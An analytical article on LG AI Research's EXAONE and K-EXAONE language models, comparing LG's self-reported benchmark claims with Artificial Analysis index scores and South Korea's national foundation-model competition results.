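# LG's EXAONE Models: Claimed Benchmark Results and Independent Reception

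## The EXAONE models and the results LG reports

EXAONE is a family of large language models from LG AI Research, the artificial-intelligence laboratory that South Korea's LG Group launched in December 2020. The name stands for "Expert AI for Everyone". The laboratory showed the first EXAONE, a 300-billion-parameter system for text and images, a year after its launch. EXAONE 3.0 came out in August 2024 and EXAONE 3.5 that December, when LG (2024) advertised top performance among open models on 20 benchmarks. LG AI Research's *EXAONE Deep Released* later introduced a model for step-by-step reasoning.

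LG has made a larger claim for its releases since July 2025. In *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026), LG AI Research wrote that its benchmark performance had "secured South Korea's position among the world's top AI models". Much of the evidence for that claim comes from LG.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the licence permits commercial use. Outsiders can run such a model on their own hardware, modify it and, more relevant here, test it without asking the developer. Users of a closed model can only send it requests through the developer's service.

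A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, AIME of problems from an American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified of real software faults for the model to repair. SWE-bench is an agentic benchmark, which means the model has to work through many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. The scores discussed here run from 0 to 100. The same model can score quite differently depending on the prompt, the tools and how long it may reason before it answers, so it matters whether a score is self-reported, meaning the model's developer measured and published it.

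The models with "K-" in their names come from the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a competition in which South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT supports domestic teams and eliminates some at each round. Choi, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *K-EXAONE Technical Report* that LG wanted the help because Korea was short of AI data centres and chips, so its developers had kept to models of tens of billions of parameters while open-weight models elsewhere were approaching a trillion. The government provided graphics processors. Five teams competed in the first round and four in the second: LG, SK Telecom and the younger firms Upstage and Motif Technologies. 서 (2026) reported in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* that all four published their models' weights.

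| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 32 billion (and a 1.2-billion version) | all | yes |
| K-EXAONE | December 2025 | 236 billion | 23 billion | yes |
| EXAONE 4.5 | April 2026 | 33 billion | all | yes |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | July 2026 | 750 billion | 37 billion | yes |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 | November 2026 | not announced | not announced | none announced; free API |

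The K- models have fewer active parameters than total parameters because they use a design called mixture of experts. Most layers of K-EXAONE contain 128 small sub-networks, the experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router picks eight of them, and a ninth always runs. The model stores 236 billion parameters but computes with only about 23 billion at a time. LG made K-EXAONE 2.0 by enlarging the trained K-EXAONE in depth and width and training it further, which takes less compute than starting again.

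### K-EXAONE and the average of 72

LG's headline result for K-EXAONE was an average of 72 points over 13 benchmarks, with first place among the five Korean teams in 10 of them. LG produced these results itself, but they were easy to mistake for the government's because the government chose the same 13 tests as the criteria for the first stage of its national model project. The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* reported the ten wins as part of the project's first-round evaluation, which had not yet finished, and illustrated them with a graph from LG. Two weeks earlier, Asia Business Daily's *Reduced Computation, Outperforming ChatGPT... LG AI Research Unveils 'K-Exaone'* had attributed the 13-benchmark result to LG's self-assessment.

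That average does not show how K-EXAONE compares with foreign models either. The December coverage gave the average as 104% of an unexplained "target" and named two foreign models that K-EXAONE had supposedly matched or beaten, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. LG's January release does not give either model's average over the 13 tests. The "ChatGPT" in the newspaper's headline seems to have been gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized open-weight model, rather than the model then running OpenAI's commercial service.

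The technical report gives more detail and makes more modest claims. Its summary describes K-EXAONE's performance as "comparable to open-weight models of similar size", and its tables support that. LG compared the model with its own EXAONE 4.0 and three foreign models: gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. LG AI Research explains in *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* that it chose the foreign models as the best open-weight models in their class. In the report's main table, K-EXAONE scores higher than gpt-oss-120b on 16 of the 26 rows they share, and higher than Qwen3 on 16 of 26. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has nearly three times as many total parameters, scores higher than K-EXAONE on 20 of 27. K-EXAONE beats all three on only two rows, a simulated retail-service task and KGC-Safety.

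KGC-Safety is LG's own benchmark. It tests whether a model handles harmful or sensitive requests in line with Korean social norms as well as global ones. K-EXAONE scored 96.1, against 73.0 for DeepSeek and 66.2 for Qwen3, while the older EXAONE 4.0 came last of the five models with 58.0. It is reasonable for a laboratory to write a test for a need that foreign benchmarks ignore, but a developer that defines what a good answer is and trains its model with the same idea in mind should be expected to score best. Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* gave K-EXAONE a slightly higher score of 97.83, as an average over four categories.

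For rival models, LG copied the developer's official score where one existed, marking it with an asterisk, and otherwise ran the model itself with the developer's recommended settings. This is common practice and LG is open about it, but a single row can mix different procedures. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, LG tested K-EXAONE and Qwen3 with a simple agent program called mini-SWE-agent, and they scored 49.4 and 25.0 respectively. The scores for gpt-oss-120b (62.4) and DeepSeek (73.1) are official figures from elsewhere. The choice of agent program could explain part of K-EXAONE's deficit to those two models, and part of its lead over Qwen3.

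Reasoning settings make a bigger difference than any of this. K-EXAONE can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, and LG's main comparison chart uses only reasoning models. On AIME 2025, K-EXAONE scores 92.8 with reasoning, practically level with its three rivals. Without reasoning it scores 44.6, while the corresponding Qwen3 model scores 70.3. On the programming test LiveCodeBench v6, K-EXAONE drops from 80.7 to 44.6. With reasoning switched off to save time or money, it compares much less well with its competitors than it does in LG's chart.

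The comparison between K-EXAONE and EXAONE 4.0 is cleaner, since LG ran nearly all the tests on both models. With reasoning on, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 36.0 to 67.3, and the score on a simulated telecoms-support task, which tests tool use, rose from 23.7 to 73.5. On KMMLU-Pro, which covers Korean professional knowledge, the score fell slightly, from 67.7 to 67.3, although K-EXAONE has seven times as many parameters.

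LG compared EXAONE 4.5, a smaller model that reads images as well as text, with a different set of rivals that included closed American models. It claimed a higher average over 13 benchmarks than GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. Three of the 13 tests cover general visual understanding and five cover documents and charts. For coding, Digital Today reported a comparison with yet another model, Google's Gemma 4, which EXAONE 4.5 beat by 81.4 to 80.0 on LiveCodeBench v6. A 1.4-point lead on one test is weak evidence for a general claim about coding.

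### K-EXAONE 2.0 against its own model card

When LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026, LG AI Research announced an average of 70.1 over 24 benchmarks, up from 63.3 for K-EXAONE. The model card, the page of documentation that accompanies the weights, has 24 rows in the same nine categories. An unweighted mean of those rows comes to 73.3 for the new model and 66.9 for the old one, so LG must have weighted the tests somehow or used slightly different ones. This hardly affects the claim of progress, which is about ten per cent either way. The more useful thing about the card is that it allows the same sum for the rivals, whose averages LG left out of its announcement. These are some of the scores that LG AI Research gives there, with the means added:

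| Benchmark | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total / active parameters | 236B / 23B | 750B / 37B | 397B / 17B | 754B / 40B | 1.6T / 49B |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.6 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 37.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.4 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 30.3 | 43.8 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
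| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional knowledge) | 67.3 | 69.1 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 |
| OpenAI-MRCR (retrieval from long texts) | 52.3 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 53.5 | 56.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 66.3 |
| KGC-Safety | 96.1 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 69.3 | 82.8 |
| ROK-Fortress (geopolitical safety) | 60.9 | 89.5 | 86.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 |
| Unweighted mean of all 24 rows | 66.9 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 74.1 | 78.3 |

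K-EXAONE 2.0 comes last of the four current models on LG's selection of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is ahead of it on 21 of the 24 rows, Qwen3.5 on 19 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on 18. K-EXAONE 2.0 is half the size of DeepSeek's model, which may partly explain that gap, but it is about twice the size of Qwen3.5 and almost exactly the same size as GLM-5.1. It beats all three models only on OpenAI-MRCR and the two safety tests. Without the safety tests, it trails GLM-5.1 by three points instead of less than one.

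The Korean results are perhaps the most surprising. All three Chinese models score at least six points higher than EXAONE on KMMLU-Pro and also lead on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture. A national model that trails on graduate-level physics might still be justified if it knew Korea better than foreign models do.

LG's announcement is more favorable, mostly because of which rivals it chooses for each claim. On long texts it correctly reports an average more than 10% above GLM-5.1's over three benchmarks (80.1 against 72.5), but it leaves out Qwen3.5, which averages 83.3, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averages 83.5. For agentic tool use LG cites a banking task on which K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 14.2, above GLM-5.1 at 11.5 and Qwen3.5 at 13.4. It omits DeepSeek's 25.8 and the old K-EXAONE's score, which was also 14.2. For instruction following LG says its model is level with all three rivals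 but gives no scores; on the card K-EXAONE 2.0 is behind each of them on both tests. The announcement gives figures for all three rivals only on safety, where K-EXAONE 2.0 averages 94.6, against 89.0 for Qwen3.5, 71.3 for GLM-5.1 and 65.2 for DeepSeek.

The improvement over the first K-EXAONE is still real. The new model scores higher on 19 of the 24 rows and lower on four, and its gain of nearly 19 points on SWE-bench Verified is large. But the gains are uneven. OpenAI-MRCR and ROK-Fortress together account for almost half of the rise in the unweighted mean, while scores fell slightly on MMLU-Pro and one of the mathematics contests. The overall gain is modest for a model three times the size, and LG more or less conceded this. 박 (2026), in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*, reported that Woohyung Lim, co-president of LG AI Research, said in August that the gain over the first round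 might look somewhat gradual. Lim described the enlargement as a technical step that LG had to take on the way to a frontier model.

### K-EXAONE 2.5 and the 70% gain

On 9 November 2026 LG presented K-EXAONE 2.5, the second-round model with eight weeks of further training. LG calls it a technology-verification model, a trial of training methods meant for the third round of the national project. The company opened a free API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, but did not announce a download of the weights. Outsiders can therefore test K-EXAONE 2.5 only while LG keeps the service running, and they cannot inspect the model behind it.

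LG claims that the model's combined score on 24 indicators rose by more than 70%. 전 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, ‘K-엑사원 2.5’ 무료로 푼다...8주 추가 학습에 성능 70%↑*, points out that this compares the model with LG's own earlier one and doesn't show how far it is from competitors. The figure also cannot be a 70% rise in the July average of 70.1, because that would give about 119 on a scale that stops at 100. LG may have used a harder set of 24 tests on which the older model scored low. Or it may have averaged the percentage gains from each test, in which case a jump from 10 to 40 on a single benchmark counts as 300%. Without the list of tests and the formula, the figure is nearly impossible to interpret.

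LG published four individual scores for K-EXAONE 2.5, all on agentic benchmarks, beside those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3. On AutomationBench, which covers office automation, K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6, against 74.9 for DeepSeek and 71.6 for GLM. On BrowseComp, which tests searching the web for facts, it scored 78.0, against 75.8 for DeepSeek and 79.0 for GLM. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software development, it scored 59.2, just above DeepSeek's 58.4 and well below GLM's 64.0. On Claw-Eval, which covers problems from working life, it scored 77.3, against 75.8 for DeepSeek and 77.6 for GLM. 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, states that these are LG's own measurements on open datasets.

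If these results hold up, K-EXAONE 2.5 is much closer to its chosen rivals than K-EXAONE 2.0 was. Some of that may be due to LG's choice of rivals. In July LG compared its model with DeepSeek's Pro model, and in November with a Flash model, a name developers usually give to a lighter and cheaper version. The new results also cover only four agentic tests, and LG gave no new scores for knowledge, mathematics or Korean.

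Claw-Eval is the only one of the four that also appears on the July model card, where K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 77.7. The score did not improve after eight weeks of training. This is more likely due to a change in the test or the set-up than to a lack of progress, because GLM's score also fell, from 84.4 for version 5.1 to 77.6 for the newer 5.3. Either way, the November scores can't be treated as a continuation of the July ones.

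Self-reported scores are most useful when the testing procedure stays fixed. The July card for K-EXAONE 2.0 repeats many of K-EXAONE's January scores unchanged, so the rise on SWE-bench Verified from 49.4 to 68.2 gives some confidence that the model improved, at least at that kind of task. The card is weaker evidence of how the model ranks against others, because LG chooses which models to include. It omits the other three Korean models in the second round, though LG may have had little time to test them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis did test all four, and 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* that by 13 August K-EXAONE 2.0 ranked last among them, with 31 points to Motif's 47.

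## What Artificial Analysis measured

Artificial Analysis runs its own benchmarks and combines the results into one score out of 100, the Intelligence Index. The scores are useful for judging EXAONE because LG doesn't choose the tests or the models it is compared with. But Artificial Analysis changes the tests often, several times in September 2026 alone, and a change can affect every model's score.

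The index is a weighted average of test scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm gives every model the same instructions without worked examples, lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and generally counts only first attempts. It runs many of the tests several times and averages the results. Programs check some of the answers, and other language models grade those that require judgement. Because office work often has no single right answer, the graders compare two models' documents, and the firm converts the wins and losses into an Elo rating, as in chess. To put the rating from its own office-work test, AA-Briefcase, on the index's scale, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between zero and one.

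The tests are primarily text-based and in English. Artificial Analysis measures Korean in a separate multilingual index, so unusually strong Korean does not raise a model's score on these tests.

### Why one model has several scores

An index version is the set of tests and weights the firm used to compute a score. The firm usually drops a test once the best models score too high on it to be told apart. In January 2026, version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, all of which LG kept using that year. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists the replacements: office tasks, unpublished physics problems (CritPt) and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new version, down from 73 on the previous one.

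The later versions moved further towards agentic work. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, three agentic tests of office work, command-line tasks and banking support made up half of the score. Version 4.1.1, released on 6 August, kept the same nine evaluations but replaced most of the graders, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most models' scores changed by less than a point.

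In version 4.2, released on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test sets from 20% to 40%. The firm withholds the questions or answers in these sets so that developers can't train on them. In version 5, released in late October, four tests that the firm describes as wholly or partly private account for at least 45% of the weight.

These are the EXAONE scores by version, with the best open-weight model where the figure is known:

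| Index version | EXAONE 4.0 | EXAONE 4.5 | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (July 2025) | 64 | – | – | – | – |
| 3.0 (December 2025) | 43 | – | – | – | – |
| 4.0 (January to June 2026) | – | 30 | 32 | – | 42 (GLM-4.7, January) |
| 4.1.1 (August 2026) | – | – | 22 | 31 | 60 (Kimi K3) |
| 4.3.2 (October 2026) | – | 13 (estimate) | 14 (estimate) | – | – |
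| 5 (from late October 2026) | – | – | – | 7.6 | – |

The scores fall as you read down the table because the index changed, not because LG's models got steadily worse. EXAONE 4.0 scored 64 points in July 2025, when LG announced that it ranked eleventh in the world and fourth among open-weight models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models*. By December, after the index had moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 and added harder tests of tool use, the same model scored 43. Upstage's Solar Pro 2 dropped by almost the same amount, from 58 to 38, so LG's lead over it hardly changed.

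Two newer Korean models ranked just ahead of EXAONE 4.0 in December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. A 12.7-billion-parameter model from Motif scored 45 points, and a Naver model scored 44.

K-EXAONE's score drops even more clearly across versions. It scored 32 on version 4.0, which The Korea Times (2026) reported made it first in Korea and seventh among open-weight models worldwide. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* lists it at 22 on version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* gives an estimated 14 on version 4.3.2.

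The firm's results for individual tests largely explain the fall. Artificial Analysis measured 74.3 for K-EXAONE on the telecoms-support task and 64.7 on IFBench. Version 4.1 removed both. A banking task replaced the telecoms one, and K-EXAONE scores only 14.2 on banking in LG's July model card. Version 4.2 then removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which K-EXAONE had scored 78.3. The revisions dropped these tests because most strong models also did well on them.

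A new version of the index can change rankings as well as scores. 장 (2026), in *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관*, cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ranked behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on 3 September and rose to second place overall the next day, when version 4.2 replaced the old index. For this reason, Raschka (2026) keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields in an online gallery of model designs.

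### K-EXAONE 2.0 against its predecessor and its rivals

Scores from the same version can be compared, and on version 4.1.1 K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 and K-EXAONE scored 22. That is a rise of about 40%, much more than the roughly 10% LG reported on its own 24 tests, so LG's choice of tests understated the improvement. The 22 may be partly an estimate, because Artificial Analysis's list of the tests it has run on K-EXAONE lacks three of the nine in version 4.1.1. The nine-point gain is still the best outside evidence that K-EXAONE 2.0 was real progress for LG.

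The best open-weight models improved faster. In January, K-EXAONE scored 32, which was 76% of the 42 scored by the leading open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-4.7. In August, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31, which was 52% of the 60 scored by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 was clearly in front at that point, as Willison's *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* put the newest GLM and DeepSeek models at 53 on 17 August.

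Part of the fall from 76% to 52% may come from the tests, because the two leaders' scores come from different versions of the index, and the later one gives more weight to agentic tasks, where K-EXAONE was weak. Scores from version 4.1 alone give a cleaner comparison. When that version appeared in June, the best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, had 44 points. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points on the same version. If LG had released K-EXAONE 2.0 in June, it would have had about 70% of the leader's score. LG released it on 31 July, two weeks after the leading score had risen by 13 points.

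Kimi K3 is also much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters to K-EXAONE 2.0's 750 billion, but size doesn't account for the other results. The Korean scores of 13 August, reported in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026), run almost in reverse order of size. Motif 3 scored 47 with 314 billion parameters, Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37 with 250 billion, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 with 692 billion. K-EXAONE 2.0 was the largest of the four and came last. Two weeks later Upstage had another model on the list, Solar Pro 4, with a score of 42 (*A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?*, Money Today, 2026).

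Motif 3 ranked fourth among open-weight models worldwide in August. The index gives fairly good support to the claim that Korea has a competitive open-weight model, but that support comes from Motif's and Upstage's models. LG had ranked first among Korean developers in July 2025 and again in January 2026.

LG looks better among small models. Dataconomy's *exaone-4-5-33b (Reasoning)* lists a score of 30 on version 4.0 for EXAONE 4.5, which has 33 billion parameters, against a median of 15 for open-weight models of its size. That was only two points behind K-EXAONE, which is seven times as large. In October, Artificial Analysis' *EXAONE 4.5 33B (Reasoning)* estimated the smaller model's score at 13, against a median of 8, and still counted it among the leading models of its size. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE (Reasoning)* estimated the larger model's score at 14, below the median of 19 for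 large models.

Beating the median of a size class is fairly easy, however, since the class includes many old and experimental models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is slightly smaller than EXAONE 4.5, scored 52 on version 4.1.1 in August. EXAONE 4.5 would probably have scored about 20 on that version, judging by how closely its scores track K-EXAONE's on the other two. Even K-EXAONE 2.0, which has nearly 28 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, scored 21 points lower than Qwen.

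### The same tests, run by LG and by the firm

LG reported an average of 70.1 for K-EXAONE 2.0, while Artificial Analysis gave it 31. The gap might suggest that LG inflated its scores, which can be checked because several benchmarks appear in both LG's documents and Artificial Analysis's results. The outside scores below come from Artificial Analysis for K-EXAONE and from Opper's page *K-EXAONE 2.0* for K-EXAONE 2.0. Opper sells access to many models through one service and lists independent test results for each.

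| Model and benchmark | LG's score | Outside score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.8 | 90.3 | −2.5 |
| K-EXAONE, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.7 | 76.8 | −3.9 |
| K-EXAONE, IFBench (following instructions) | 67.3 | 64.7 | −2.6 |
| K-EXAONE, telecoms support | 73.5 | 74.3 | +0.8 |
| K-EXAONE, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 13.9 | +0.3 |
| K-EXAONE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 0 |
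| K-EXAONE, AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 53.5 | 61.3 | +7.8 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, Humanity's Last Exam | 18.3 | 19 | +0.7 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0, AA-LCR | 56.2 | 60 | +3.8 |

Artificial Analysis's scores largely support LG's figures. LG's are somewhat higher on three rows, lower on five and the same on one. Over the seven K-EXAONE rows, the two averages are both about 58.8.

Not every row compares two runs of the same test, though none of the exceptions suggests that LG exaggerated. LG used the sixth edition of LiveCodeBench, and Artificial Analysis may have used another. Artificial Analysis measured K-EXAONE on a revised AA-LCR with a corrected answer key, which probably explains why its score is so much higher than LG's. The two Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores match exactly, so LG may have copied the firm's number.

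The difference between 70 and 31 therefore comes from the choice of tests. LG's 24 tests include the two safety benchmarks on which K-EXAONE 2.0 did well, and MMLU-Pro, which Artificial Analysis had dropped from the index six months earlier. In August, the index had no safety tests and gave half its weight to agentic work.

This also affects the comparison with rivals. K-EXAONE 2.0's unweighted mean across LG's 24 rows is 94% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. On the index, its score is about 70% of DeepSeek's 44 from June. When a test suite contains many tasks that every good model can do, the averages bunch near the top, and a model well behind on the hard tasks can look nearly level.

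### Version 5 and the missing score for K-EXAONE 2.5

K-EXAONE 2.0's score of 7.6 on version 5 also comes from Opper's page and is consistent with Artificial Analysis's published weights. Opper lists 1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which requires changes to real open-source software, and 0% on both Terminal-Bench tests. The model scored 4% each on office automation, long professional documents and the hardest CritPt physics problems. Its AA-Briefcase rating is 651, not far above 500, where credit in the index begins. After weighting, all the tests except AA-Omniscience together contribute about 2.7 points to the score.

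The remaining points, roughly five of the 7.6, come from AA-Omniscience, where a model also earns credit for avoiding a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. K-EXAONE 2.0 scores close to zero on the agentic tests.

K-EXAONE 2.0 scores low for its class on version 5, though version 5 is hard for every model and scores near zero don't separate weak models very well. Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model, scores 26.0 on version 5 in Raschka's gallery. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* gives SK Telecom's model 9 points, against a median of 23 for large open-weight models, and counts it among the least intelligent models of its size. K-EXAONE 2.0 scores slightly lower than SK Telecom's model.

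K-EXAONE 2.5 does not seem to have an index score yet. In early December, Artificial Analysis's page for the original K-EXAONE still listed K-EXAONE 2.0 as LG's newer release. A score for 2.5 would be informative because AutomationBench, one of the four tests LG published for it in November, is also part of version 5 of the index. LG reported 74.6 for K-EXAONE 2.5, while K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 4% on Artificial Analysis's version of the test. These numbers aren't directly comparable because LG used open data, while Artificial Analysis uses 657 withheld tasks and gives no credit for a task if the model breaks any condition it was supposed to preserve. Still, a large improvement in office automation should also raise the score on the withheld tasks, and LG's free API should make them easier to run.

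### The dispute over benchmark over-optimisation

Benchmark over-optimisation, often called "benchmaxxing", is training that raises scores on particular tests more than it raises general ability. In Korea, the debate about it was mainly over Motif, which had the highest index score of the four teams in August but did badly with the government's expert and user panels and left the competition. If the other teams' scores were inflated, LG's last place on the index would be much weaker evidence that its model was less capable than theirs.

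The suspicion is plausible. 장 points to companies, such as the American firm AfterQuery, that sell data and training methods for raising scores on specific benchmarks. In August, only about a fifth of the index came from private test sets, so a developer could have trained for most of the rest.

Others objected to the index without accusing anyone. A member of a subcommittee of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee told Kim that the index was useful for quick comparisons but could not fully assess agents that work in many stages. SK Telecom and Upstage also warned against relying on a single measure, while LG made no statement.

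Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, took the other side. They allowed that one could argue Motif 3 was over-optimised, but said that a gap of ten points or more on the index has almost always gone with a large improvement in capability. Motif led LG by 16. Their examples are successive models from leading American laboratories, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the rule may be less reliable for a start-up of fewer than 30 people in a contest that awarded 25 of its 100 points for this very index. As a reason to think that Motif 3 was better than K-EXAONE 2.0 by some margin, it seems sound to me​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

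## Government, university and exam evaluations

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT marks each team in the national model project out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of outside experts and 25 for ratings by people who try the models. LG came first of five teams in January and third of four in August 2026. Motif led LG by 16 points on the Intelligence Index that month, but the index accounts for only part of the result, and the government dropped Motif and kept LG.

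### The first round

In January, LG scored 90.2 out of 100 in South Korea's national AI foundation model race, where the five teams averaged 79.7. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) breaks LG's score down into 33.6 out of 40 for benchmarks, 31.6 out of 35 from experts and 25 out of 25 from users.

Half of the benchmark points came from the 13 tests on which LG had reported an average of 72. LG scored 14.4 out of 20 on them, which is exactly 72%. The evaluators either ran the tests themselves and got the same average or used LG's figure, and the score adds to LG's own evidence only if they ran the tests. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, supplied another test, on which LG and SK Telecom tied at 9.2 out of 10. LG and Upstage both got full marks on what the newspaper calls target-specific benchmarks.

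LG's perfect user score of 25 probably shows only that it came first, not by how much. The score came from 49 specialised users, including founders of AI start-ups, who rated websites built on the teams' models for usability and cost. All 49 are unlikely to have given LG top marks for everything, so the ministry probably scaled the ratings to give the best team 25.

This round eliminated NC AI, which finished last, and Naver Cloud, which the ministry disqualified for using image and audio components that another developer had trained. Motif won the vacant place in an extra selection. That selection later drew criticism when 최 (2026), in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, reported from a parliamentary audit that five of its eight reviewers had judged earlier stages of the project.

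### How LG advanced from last place on the index

For the second round, the ministry replaced the 13 tests with the Intelligence Index, worth 25 points, and gave the NIA test the other 15. Developers usually ask Artificial Analysis for an evaluation, but *Motif3 Ranks No. 1 in Global AI Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry commissioned this one. The firm tested a version of LG's model labelled K-EXAONE 2.0 0803. The ministry divided the user points between 49 heads of AI start-ups (15 points) and 185 members of the public (10 points).

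On 18 August the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance, without giving the teams' scores. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the ministry thought the first round's published results had brought the winners more recognition than their scores deserved and might have stigmatised the others. After complaints about transparency it named the winner of each category on 20 August. A week later Motif asked for the full results, the other teams agreed, and the ministry released them. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, lists these marks:

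| Component (maximum) | LG | SK Telecom | Upstage | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (25) | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| NIA test (15) | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts (35) | 29.5 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads (15) | 11.3 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| General public (10) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 69.0 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 65.8 |

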